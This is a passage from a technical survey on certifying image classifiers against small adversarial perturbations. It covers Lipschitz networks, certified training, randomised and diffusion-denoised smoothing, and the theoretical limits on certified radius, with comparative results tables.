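A different approach is to build the network so that its sensitivity is known in advance. If a network has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance d moves its list of class scores by at most L × d. The certificate then needs only L and the scores from one run of the network. For the ℓ2 norm, the certified radius is

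(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L).

The √2 appears because an attacker closes the gap most efficiently by lowering the highest score and raising the runner-up by equal amounts. For a network with a single score, like the one in the example, the radius is |score|/L.

The usual way to bound L is to multiply the constants of the individual layers. In the original example, the first layer stretches every vector by √2, the ReLU never increases distances, and the final weights (−2, 1) have length √5. The product is √10 ≈ 3.16, so the certified radius at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.5/3.16 ≈ 0.158. The corners of the attacker's square are 0.141 away, so this certificate covers the whole square. It is also exact, because the score reaches zero at (0.55, 0.35), at a distance of 0.158.

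The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a loose bound when the layers stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the network's true constant is 1. The product of the layers' constants is 4, which makes the certified radius a quarter of what the true constant would give.

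Designers avoid this with orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Ordinary training steps would destroy orthogonality, and the usual ways of restoring it are slow. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) update each matrix by multiplying it by an approximate rotation, which takes at most five extra matrix multiplications per step. They also replace convolutions, the standard layers for combining neighbouring pixels, with operations that shift some of the network's internal values by one position. They prove that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with its sign reversed.

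These changes allowed them to train networks with up to two billion parameters. The table shows their best certified accuracy under the ℓ2 norm. The CIFAR-10 network also learned from synthetic images, and the two ImageNet results come from separately trained networks.

| Data | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
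| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The gain is large at radius 1.0, where the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison certified 14.2% of ImageNet. It is small at radius 0.14, because BRONet, an earlier network with 86 million parameters and synthetic training images, had already certified 40.7%.

### Certified training and its cost

Verifiers can prove little about a network that was not trained for verification. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial examples. It withstood a strong set of attacks on 72% of test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, but α,β-CROWN could not verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

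Certified training makes the proof easier by changing what the network learns. Ideally, training would minimise the worst loss that any permitted disturbance can cause, but computing that loss is as hard as verifying the network. An attack gives an underestimate, because a worse disturbance may exist. Interval bound propagation gives an overestimate. Many recent methods combine the two, for example by minimising

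(1 − w) × loss under attack + w × loss from interval bounds,

where the weight w sets the balance. The combined loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, but this does not weaken the certificates, because a verifier computes them after training.

Loose interval bounds usually work better in training than tighter linear bounds. One explanation is that tighter bounds change abruptly as the weights change, which makes the loss harder to minimise. After training, verifiers still use the tighter bounds.

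Two methods from 2026 also use a second network, called a teacher, trained on adversarial examples. Melis and colleagues train the certified network to give each attacked image the class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean version. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains the certified network to match the teacher's internal features. The table gives their results and those of SortNet, a Lipschitz network designed for the ℓ∞ norm. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes, and the ImageNet photographs are reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

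| Data | ℓ∞ radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Melis and colleagues | 40.1% | 28.2% |
| ImageNet, reduced | 1/255 | De Palma | 28.6% | 14.1% |

These figures may not be the highest available. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned older methods more thoroughly in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* and found settings that beat previously published results. They conclude that recent progress has been smaller than it appeared, especially at larger radii.

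Certified networks have substantially lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues' certified network was 9 percentage points less accurate than its teacher at radius 2/255 and 20 points less accurate at 8/255. Lipschitz networks have a similar trade-off. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reports 91.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network trained for accuracy and 74% for one trained for certificates.

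### Comparison with smoothing

| | Bound propagation, with or without branch and bound | Lipschitz networks | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Certain | Certain | Stated confidence, such as 99.9% |
| Usual norm | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| Architecture | Many types, usually with special training | Specially designed layers | Any classifier |
| Cost of a certificate | Two runs of the network for intervals, minutes for branch and bound | One run | About 100,000 runs |
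| Scale | Mostly networks of a few million parameters and small images | Two billion parameters, ImageNet | Any size of network, ImageNet |

Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute, and that reducing this chance requires many more samples. But reducing it doesn't always require more samples. If 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same class, lowering the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million with the same samples reduces the certified radius by less than 1%.

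Deterministic certificates also depend on correct software. In the 2025 competition, the organisers recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples from three of the seven tools. They also found disturbances that changed a network's output on one computer but not on another, because of rounding.

A certificate in one norm can cover attacks in another, but an ℓ2 certificate needs a much larger radius to cover an ℓ∞ attack. On CIFAR-10, changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, so an ℓ2 certificate must reach that radius to cover the ℓ∞ attack. BRONet, introduced in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), certified 42.5% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.42, but attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 21%. Networks trained with interval bounds certify about 35% at the same ℓ∞ radius.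 At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the equivalent ℓ2 radius is only 0.43, which is within smoothing's usual range, so specialised ℓ∞ methods have less of an advantage.

**Architecture.** Smoothing does not change the classifier's internals. Lipschitz networks must avoid or replace components that are hard to bound, including attention, the central mechanism in transformers. Bound propagation can handle transformers in principle, but the two transformers that classified images in the competition had only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The competition's other networks with transformer components were larger, but no more than five of their inputs could vary.

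**Speed at test time.** Lipschitz networks are by far the fastest to certify. Branch and bound may take as long as smoothing or longer, and De Palma allowed it up to 600 seconds per image. But a network certified by any of the deterministic methods needs only one run to make a prediction, while a smoothed classifier needs perhaps 100. This matters for a policy that must act many times a second.

On ImageNet, smoothing is well ahead. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used it to certify 37% of their test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 and 49% at 0.5. A two-billion-parameter Lipschitz network from 2026 certified 22.4% at radius 1.0. Another network of the same size, trained separately for the much smaller radius of 0.14, certified only 41.2% at that radius.

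Smoothing may lead on ImageNet even under the ℓ∞ norm. Cohen and colleagues certified 19% of full-size images at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0, which covers every ℓ∞ disturbance up to 1/255. De Palma certified 14.1% at that ℓ∞ radius, but on smaller images, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Deterministic methods work best on small images at larger ℓ∞ radii and on small networks with few inputs, where complete verifiers can often prove or disprove that a property holds. Many control policies are this small. Researchers have applied bound propagation to Q-networks, which score a policy's possible actions, and to whole feedback loops.

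## Training, denoising and choosing the noise

The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, but it gives a useful radius only if the classifier returns the same class for most noisy copies of an image. Networks trained on images without added noise rarely do. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed a standard ResNet-50 and certified only 4% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a smoothed standard network classified about 10% of undisturbed images correctly, no better than guessing among the ten classes.

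When images are heavily noised, the votes of an ordinarily trained network spread across classes. Cohen and colleagues trace this to the training data. In an input with thousands of coordinates, Gaussian noise almost never has a total size close to zero, so noisy images hardly overlap with ordinary photographs, and ordinary training does not teach the network to classify them correctly.

### Training on noisy images

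The simplest remedy is to add fresh Gaussian noise to every training image and keep the label. Cohen and colleagues trained their 2019 classifiers this way, with a separate network for each noise level. In the comparison by Salman, Sun and colleagues, training with noise raised the ResNet-50's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 52%.

Noisy training lowers the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class on one noisy copy of the input. Smoothing depends more closely on −log(average p), the loss of the averaged prediction. The first quantity is an upper bound on the second, so reducing it also tends to reduce the smoothed classifier's loss.

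### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

Adversarial training attacks each training image and then trains the network on the attacked version. Salman and colleagues adapted it to smoothing in 2019 by attacking the smoothed classifier instead of the base classifier. For each training image, their method:

1. Draws between one and eight samples of noise.
2. Moves the image, within a fixed ℓ2 distance, in the direction that most increases −log(average p) over the noisy copies.
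3. Repeats the move for a few steps with the same noise.
4. Trains the network on the noisy copies of the attacked image, with the original label.

An earlier attack by Cohen and colleagues maximised the average of −log(p) instead, and it worked poorly. A two-class example with two noisy copies shows why. One disturbance lowers the correct class's probabilities to 0.9 and 0.0001, and another lowers both to 0.4. The average of −log(p) is 4.66 for the first and 0.92 for the second, so the earlier attack selects the first, which changes only one vote. The loss of the averaged prediction is 0.80 for the first and 0.92 for the second, so the newer attack selects the second, which changes both votes.

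On ImageNet, adversarial training of the smoothed classifier raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 9% to 17% at radius 3.5. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably worse certificates because it does not prepare the network for noise.

Adversarial training guarantees nothing by itself. The certificates still come from counting the finished network's votes.

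### Consistency losses

The attack makes training slow, because every step needs extra runs of the network. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, dropped the attack and rewarded agreement between noisy copies directly. Their method adds a penalty to the usual loss:

λ × (average of KL(p̄ ‖ pᵢ)) + η × H(p̄).

Here pᵢ is the list of class probabilities for one noisy copy, and p̄ is the average of these lists. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far each copy's probabilities are from the average. The entropy H is high when the average is spread over many classes, so the second term favours confident predictions. λ and η are the weights of the two terms. In practice, two noisy copies per image are enough.

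On CIFAR-10 the penalty matched adversarial training, with certified accuracy of 58% at radius 0.5 and 38% at radius 1.0. On ImageNet it raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 37% to 44%, but at radius 0.5 only from 49% to 50%, and clean accuracy was 55% instead of 67%.

### Removing the noise before classifying

Denoised smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a denoiser, a network trained to remove the Gaussian noise, in front of it. The two together serve as the base classifier. The denoiser only needs to remove the noise that smoothing adds, not the attacker's disturbance.

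Salman, Sun and colleagues trained denoisers either to reproduce the clean image or to make the classifier give the same answer as on the clean image. The second method worked better on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a denoiser raised a standard ResNet-50's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%, and a version trained without access to the classifier's weights reached 31%. Both figures are well below the 52% achieved by training the classifier itself on noisy images. The approach that doesn't need the weights also produced certificates for commercial image-recognition services from Google, Amazon and others.

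Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, obtained much better results with a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images, and they learn to do so by predicting clean images from noisy ones at many noise levels. At each level the noisy image has the form

√α × (clean image) + √(1 − α) × (standard Gaussian noise),

where α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise grows. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image. Multiplying a smoothed copy by √α gives the diffusion model's form exactly when σ² = (1 − α)/α. For instance, σ = 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 becomes σ = 1 on the model's own scale from −1 to 1, so the matching level is α = 0.5. The diffusion model then makes one prediction of the clean image, and an unmodified classifier labels it.

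This method certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, with 82.8% clean accuracy. The best earlier method in the comparison certified 57%. Part of the gain came from a stronger classifier with 305 million parameters. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) repeated the method with a smaller classifier in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* and certified 61.0%.

Training on many noise levels also made a better denoiser. With noise at σ = 0.5, an unmodified classifier correctly labelled 72.3% of CIFAR-10 images after a standard diffusion model had denoised them, compared with 60.1% after a denoiser trained only at that noise level.

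Diffusion models normally generate an image over many steps, adding fresh noise at each. Carlini and colleagues found that a single step works better for smoothing. The full process produces sharper pictures, but the fresh noise destroys information about the original. Some of the new detail therefore belongs to a different object. A multi-step process without fresh noise avoided this problem. At σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per noisy copy instead of one.

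Even a single denoising step is unreliable under heavy noise. At radius 3.0 on ImageNet, the method reached 13.1% certified accuracy, compared with 20% for adversarial training. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images helps. It raised the certified accuracy of a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 from 55.7% to 63.8% at radius 0.5.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, extended the fine-tuning approach. The denoised image equals the clean image plus σ times the error in the predicted noise. They adjust each noise sample to make the resulting image as hard as possible to classify, then train the classifier on it. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 74% at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1.0, with 79% clean accuracy. They tested only 100 images, so the 64% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

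Lei and colleagues instead trained one network to replace the separate denoiser and classifier. It first learns to give similar internal representations to the same image at neighbouring noise levels, and then learns the class labels with a consistency loss. Certifying an ImageNet image with 10,000 noisy copies took 6 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 52 seconds for the diffusion denoiser and a classifier of the same size. The single network also certified slightly more images at radius 0.5, 62.6% against 61.0%.

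### Why the noise level cannot vary freely

All these methods use one σ for every input, although some images stay recognisable under much heavier noise than others. Choosing σ separately for each image could give larger radii, but the smoothing theorem would then hold only under further conditions.

Suppose a base classifier takes a single number and returns A between −1 and 1 and B everywhere else. At x = 0 with σ = 0.5, about 95% of the noisy copies receive A, and the formula gives a radius of about 0.85. If the rule for choosing the noise sets σ = 2 at x = 0.1, only 38% of the copies there receive A, so a disturbance of 0.1, which is within that radius, changes the prediction to B. The proof assumes that a disturbance shifts the noisy copies without changing their spread, but here it also spreads them out.

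The problem is worse for images. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the ℓ2 norm of the noise is about 194 at σ = 0.5 and 198 at σ = 0.51, and it varies by only about 0.35 from one draw to the next. The two noise distributions barely overlap, so the votes under one put almost no limit on the votes under the other. Súkeník and colleagues showed in 2022 that proofs based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma therefore allow σ to change only very slowly from one input to another.

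### Dual Randomized Smoothing

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that σ does not have to be the same everywhere. It only has to stay constant within the certified radius of the input in question. Their system checks this condition with a second smoothed classifier, whose classes are noise levels:

1. The first classifier, smoothed with a fixed σ of 1.0, chooses a noise level for the image, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. Ordinary certification gives a radius Rσ within which this choice cannot change.
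2. The second classifier, smoothed with the chosen noise, labels the image. Certification gives a radius Rc for that fixed noise level.
3. The final radius is the smaller of Rσ and Rc.

Within the final radius, an attacker can change neither the noise level nor the label at that level. Each of the two certifications gets half of the failure probability α, so the chance that either is wrong is at most α. With σ = 1 and 99% of 100,000 votes for one class, splitting α reduces the radius only from 2.290 to 2.288.

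To train the first classifier, Sun and colleagues estimated the certified radius of each training image at every noise level. On ImageNet, this step alone took 42 hours on 128 GPUs. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds, against 14.1 seconds with ordinary smoothing.

The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The fixed-noise columns use a diffusion denoiser and an unmodified classifier. Multiscale is an earlier method by Jeong and Shin that always uses the largest noise level at which it can certify the input.

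| ℓ2 radius | Fixed σ = 0.25 | Fixed σ = 0.5 | Fixed σ = 1.0 | Dual, unmodified classifier | Dual, fine-tuned classifier | Multiscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 86.6 | 73.5 | 48.0 | 68.3 | 70.5 | 76.5 |
| 0.5 | 57.0 | 49.5 | 32.2 | 41.3 | 45.3 | 39.2 |
| 0.75 | 35.3 | 38.2 | 25.2 | 29.0 | 34.2 | 28.5 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 19.5 | 14.5 | 12.7 | 17.8 | 16.0 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

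Sun and colleagues report relative improvements over Multiscale of 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75, or about six percentage points each. A well-chosen fixed σ still does better for most individual radii, so the dual system is mainly useful when nobody knows in advance which radius will matter.

The ImageNet results are similar. The fine-tuned dual system certified 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at radius 1.0, while a fixed σ of 0.5 certified 64.4% and 52.4% without fine-tuning. At radius 2.0 the dual system certified 17.0%, compared with 25.2% for Multiscale and 24.0% for a fixed σ of 1.0.

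### Adaptive smoothing in several steps

A defence can also use one noisy copy of the input to decide how to process a second. Lyu and colleagues certified such two-step defences under the ℓ∞ norm in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024). They divide a fixed noise budget between the steps, using rules from differential privacy for combining noisy computations. For Gaussian noise, two copies with noise levels σ₁ and σ₂ together contain as much information about the input as one copy with noise level σ, where 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂². Two steps with equal noise therefore each need a noise level of about 0.71 to match a single step at 0.5.

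*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies similar accounting to diffusion denoising that takes several guided steps. Its method matched or slightly exceeded the certified accuracy of single-step denoising on ImageNet when using a majority vote over five denoising runs.

### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2025

The table gives certified accuracy under the ℓ2 norm, in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets. Each method's figures may come from networks trained at different noise levels. For Lei and colleagues, the clean figure is the highest at any noise level.

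| Method | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 2.0 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy training, Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49 (67) | 19 (44) | 43 (75) | 22 (66) |
| Adversarial training, Salman and colleagues, 2019 | 56 (65) | 27 (40) | 58 (76) | 38 (57) |
| Consistency loss, Jeong and Shin, 2020 | 50 (55) | 24 (41) | 58 (76) | 38 (52) |
| Diffusion denoiser, Carlini and colleagues, 2022 (fine-tuned on CIFAR-10) | 71.1 (82.8) | 29.5 (60.0) | 65.5 (91.2) | 35.5 (81.5) |
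| Single network, Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 64.0 (up to 77.4) | 32.6 (up to 77.4) | 61.4 (up to 83.6) | 39.2 (up to 83.6) |
| Denoiser with hard noise samples, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74 (79) | 40 (68) | 62.8 (75.2) | 46.6 (75.2) |

The methods were also tested with different networks. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier was trained on a much larger image collection, while Hedayatnia and colleagues used a small network of the kind common in 2019. With that small network, the fine-tuned diffusion denoiser certified 57.0% at radius 0.5, so their training method added about six percentage points.

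In 2026, Lin and colleagues also reported higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on both collections, but their certificates rely on a linear approximation, so the results are not directly comparable with those in the table.

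## What limits the certified radius, and what the radius does not say

Better training has raised certified accuracy, but the number of votes, the noise and the number of values in the input limit the certified radius, whatever base classifier the defender uses.

### The cap from sampling

Even when all n votes agree, the certification algorithm's lower bound on pA is only α^(1/n). The largest radius it can return is therefore

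σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

This cap applies even to a classifier that returns the same class for every input, although no disturbance can change its prediction. The table gives the cap for α = 0.001.

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on pA | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

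Each tenfold increase in votes adds less to the certified radius than the one before. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, roughly twice Cohen and colleagues' figure, and 5σ takes about 24 million. At the speed they reported in 2019, collecting that many for one ImageNet photograph would take more than seven hours.

Certified accuracy falls gradually as the radius grows, then drops abruptly to zero at the cap. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 votes, the radius is capped at 0.95. At this noise level, Cohen and colleagues certified 25% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.75 and none at radius 1.0.

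### More noise destroys more information

The cap is proportional to σ, so a defender can raise it by adding more noise. The table shows how more noise affected Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| Noise level σ | Cap | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
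| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 quadrupled the cap on the certified radius but lowered clean accuracy by 30 percentage points. At σ = 1.00, the standard deviation of the noise equals the range from black to white. No network can recover details that the noise has erased, so the votes split and few images get a radius near the cap.

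An image with pA = 0.99 at σ = 0.5 has a certified radius of 1.16. Doubling σ to 1 increases the radius only if pA stays above 0.88.

Noise also moves the boundaries between classes. Suppose a base classifier takes a single number and returns B if it is between −1 and 1, and A otherwise. With σ = 1, the smoothed classifier returns B only between −0.93 and 0.93. With σ = 1.4, that range shrinks to about −0.48 to 0.48. With σ = 1.5, the smoothed classifier never returns B, because at most 49.5% of the noisy copies of any input fall between −1 and 1. Mohapatra and colleagues drew attention to this kind of shrinking in 2021.

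The effect can be much stronger in an image. At σ = 0.5, the noise moves a 224-by-224 image by an ℓ2 distance of about 194. If the correct class filled a ball of radius 190 around a photograph and another class filled the space outside, nearly every noisy copy would land outside the ball, and the algorithm would certify the wrong class with a large radius. Real class regions are not balls, but the example shows that smoothing can change the predicted class even at inputs far from any boundary of the base classifier.

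### The number of pixels

Gaussian smoothing gives an ℓ2 radius, and many threat models use other norms. The ℓp norm raises the size of each change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. As p increases, the largest changes count for more, and the ℓ∞ norm is the limiting case. For p above 2, an ℓ2 certificate of radius R on an input with d values covers every ℓp disturbance up to

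R / d^(1/2 − 1/p).

A certified ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d, where d is the number of input values. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388, and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.0013, or about one third of a brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255.

Researchers usually test ℓ∞ attacks that change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels. Covering them would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 votes agreed, the sampling cap would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

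Several results from 2020 show that changing the noise helps very little for ℓp norms with p above 2. Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise that has the same symmetric distribution in every coordinate, with independent draws. Their proof uses a base classifier that adds up all the input values and compares the total with a threshold. The noise in this total has a standard deviation of σ√d, whatever the shape of the distribution. An attacker who shifts every value by t shifts the total by t × d. A shift of only σ/√d per value therefore moves the total by a full standard deviation. From this argument they derive the bound

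radius ≤ σ / (2√2 × d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × (1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB).

For the same 224-by-224 image, with σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 0.76 brightness levels. The bound implies that no other noise of this type can certify a radius above 2.3 levels.

The bound becomes looser as the votes approach unanimity. Kumar and colleagues therefore proved a second bound for a family of distributions that includes Gaussian and Laplace noise. This bound stays within a constant factor of the Gaussian certificate, and the factor is about 3.3 at pA = 0.9999.

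Uniform noise, which is equally likely to take any value between −b and b, does far worse under the ℓ∞ norm. Its certified radius is below 2b/d even when every vote agrees. At σ = 0.5, this limit is about 0.003 brightness levels. The noisy copies are spread over a cube with 150,528 dimensions, and moving the cube by 2b/d along every axis leaves only 37% of its volume overlapping its old position.

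A different noise shape could still help if it raised the base classifier's pA. Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training a separate network for each shape. At a given σ, the shape made almost no difference to pA.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved a limit for noise of any kind, including noise whose values depend on one another. Suppose the noise protects every possible base classifier against ℓp disturbances up to ε whenever the leading class is ahead by more than a share δ of the votes. Then, for at least 99% of the input values, the average squared noise must grow at least in proportion to

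d^(1 − 2/p) × ε² × (1 − δ)/δ².

Under the ℓ2 norm the exponent is zero, so the noise does not have to grow with the size of the image. Under the ℓ∞ norm the exponent is 1, so the typical size of the noise on each pixel must grow with √d.

The proof starts from the overlap between the clouds of noisy copies before and after a disturbance. If a permitted disturbance could change the probability of some set of points by more than δ, a base classifier could use that set to change the prediction. The noise must therefore be wide in every direction in which the attacker can move far. An ℓ∞ limit of ε allows a cube of disturbances whose corners are an ℓ2 distance of ε√d from the centre. Blum and colleagues found at least d/2 mutually perpendicular directions in which the attacker can move almost that far, so the noise must be wide in all of them.

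They conclude that certifying with Gaussian noise and dividing the radius by √d is almost optimal for the ℓ∞ norm. This conclusion is about how the noise must grow with d, and it does not settle a large constant factor. For attacks of 8 brightness levels and a lead of half the votes on a 224-by-224 image, their theorem requires noise with a root-mean-square size of at least 0.6, while Gaussian smoothing needs about 18. Kumar and colleagues' result closes most of this gap for independent noise, because such noise can improve on the Gaussian radius by a factor of at most 2.1 at the same vote shares.

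Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) write in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* that Hayes and, separately, Yang and colleagues also proved versions of this barrier in 2020.

### Whether larger images tolerate more noise

These results hold σ fixed as the image grows. Cohen and colleagues argue that this puts large images at a disadvantage, because an object stays recognisable under more noise when it covers more pixels.

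The proof uses averaging. A classifier that works on images of 112 by 112 pixels with noise level σ can also classify an image of 224 by 224 pixels if each two-by-two block is first averaged into one pixel. The average of four independent noise values with standard deviation 2σ has standard deviation σ. The classifier therefore gives the same votes on the larger image with twice the noise, and the ℓ2 radius doubles. The square root of the input dimension d also doubles, so the ℓ∞ radius, which is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, stays the same.

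Kumar and colleagues tested the argument on CIFAR-10 images at 8 by 8, 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 pixels. With the same noise at each size, the classifiers were more accurate on noisy images at higher resolutions, and the certified radii were larger, even for ℓp norms with p above 2.

The argument largely failed in a comparison of CIFAR-10 with ImageNet. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many values, but the typical ℓ2 radius at σ = 0.25 was not much larger. The ℓ∞ radius therefore fell by a factor close to seven, the square root of 49. People collect high-resolution images mainly for harder tasks, and distinguishing 1,000 classes requires details that averaging would remove.

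Better training has not closed the gap. With adversarial training of the smoothed classifier, Salman and colleagues certified 58% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 17% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 3.5. Both radii correspond to an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3 brightness levels.

### Votes from a second noise distribution

The barriers apply to methods that know only the vote shares under one noise distribution. Further information can rule out the worst-case base classifier.

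Li and colleagues collect votes under two distributions. The first defines the smoothed classifier as usual. They use the second only for certification, and it may be the same noise without samples longer than some length T.

An example with a single input number shows how this helps. Let σ = 1 and pA = 0.6, which normally gives a radius of 0.25. Suppose the second set of votes shows that the base classifier returns A for every noise value between −0.67 and 0.67, a range that contains half of all noise values. This rules out the usual worst case, a single boundary at 0.25. In the new worst case, the remaining votes for A, 10% of the total, come from the far end of the bell curve, on the side away from the attacker's move. Class A then keeps its majority up to a disturbance of 0.45.

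In general, Li and colleagues look for the base classifier that matches both vote shares and gives A the smallest share after the disturbance. It returns A wherever

shifted density < λ₁ × first density + λ₂ × second density.

A numerical search finds the values of λ₁ and λ₂ that reproduce the two shares. If the resulting share of A is above one half, the disturbance cannot change the prediction.

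The gain can be very large in theory. Suppose the base classifier returns A for all noise up to a length that covers a fixed share of Gaussian samples. Li and colleagues prove that, for large enough d, their method certifies an ℓ2 radius of at least

0.02σ√d.

For a 224-by-224 image at σ = 0.5, this is 3.9, twice the usual sampling cap. The corresponding ℓ∞ radius is 0.02σ, or about 2.5 brightness levels at the same σ, and it does not shrink as images grow.

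The theorem requires a modified Gaussian distribution whose samples vary widely in length. Ordinary Gaussian samples for a large image all have almost the same length, so removing the longer ones provides little information. Li and colleagues prove that without the modified noise, no method can certify a radius that grows in proportion to √d.

Sampling removes most of this gain in practice. No finite number of votes can prove that the base classifier returns A for all short noise, and even slight uncertainty about this makes the radius grow much more slowly with d.

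In their ImageNet experiments, Li and colleagues divided 100,000 samples equally between the two distributions. Double sampling raised certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 13.7% to 18.7% for a network trained on noisy images, and from 19.1% to 22.6% for one trained with the consistency loss. All four figures use the modified noise. Ordinary Gaussian noise with the standard certificate and strong training did as well or slightly better, so the method has not yet overcome the barrier in practice. Li and colleagues suggest that training designed for double sampling could change this.

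### Discarding some of the noisy copies

A defender might also count votes only from noisy copies that pass a test, such as being physically possible inputs or ones on which the base classifier is confident. The remaining votes often agree more, which appears to allow a larger radius. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that this radius can be false.

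The smoothing theorem limits how quickly the probability of a fixed set of points can change as the input moves. A class's share of the retained votes is a ratio of two probabilities, and both change. If a test discards nine out of ten copies and class A wins 90% of the rest, A wins only 9% of all copies.

In one example, the input is a single number, the noise has standard deviation σ = 1, and the test keeps only noisy copies below −1 or above 1. The base classifier returns A for the low copies and B for the high ones. At the input −0.1, class A receives 57.6% of the retained votes. The usual formula then gives a radius of 0.19, but by symmetry the prediction changes at 0, which is 0.1 away.

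Khilji and colleagues prove three results about such tests:

- If the retained set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the usual formula remains valid for the retained votes. The set of images with all pixel values between 0 and 1 is convex.
- For any fixed test, the formula is valid if sA and sB, the shares of the two leading classes among all noisy copies, replace pA and pB. The radius is then (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(sA) − Φ⁻¹(sB)).
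- For an arbitrary test, the shares among retained copies do not by themselves guarantee any radius above zero.

In the example, sA is 0.184 and sB is 0.136. The second result gives a radius of exactly 0.1, the true distance to the boundary.

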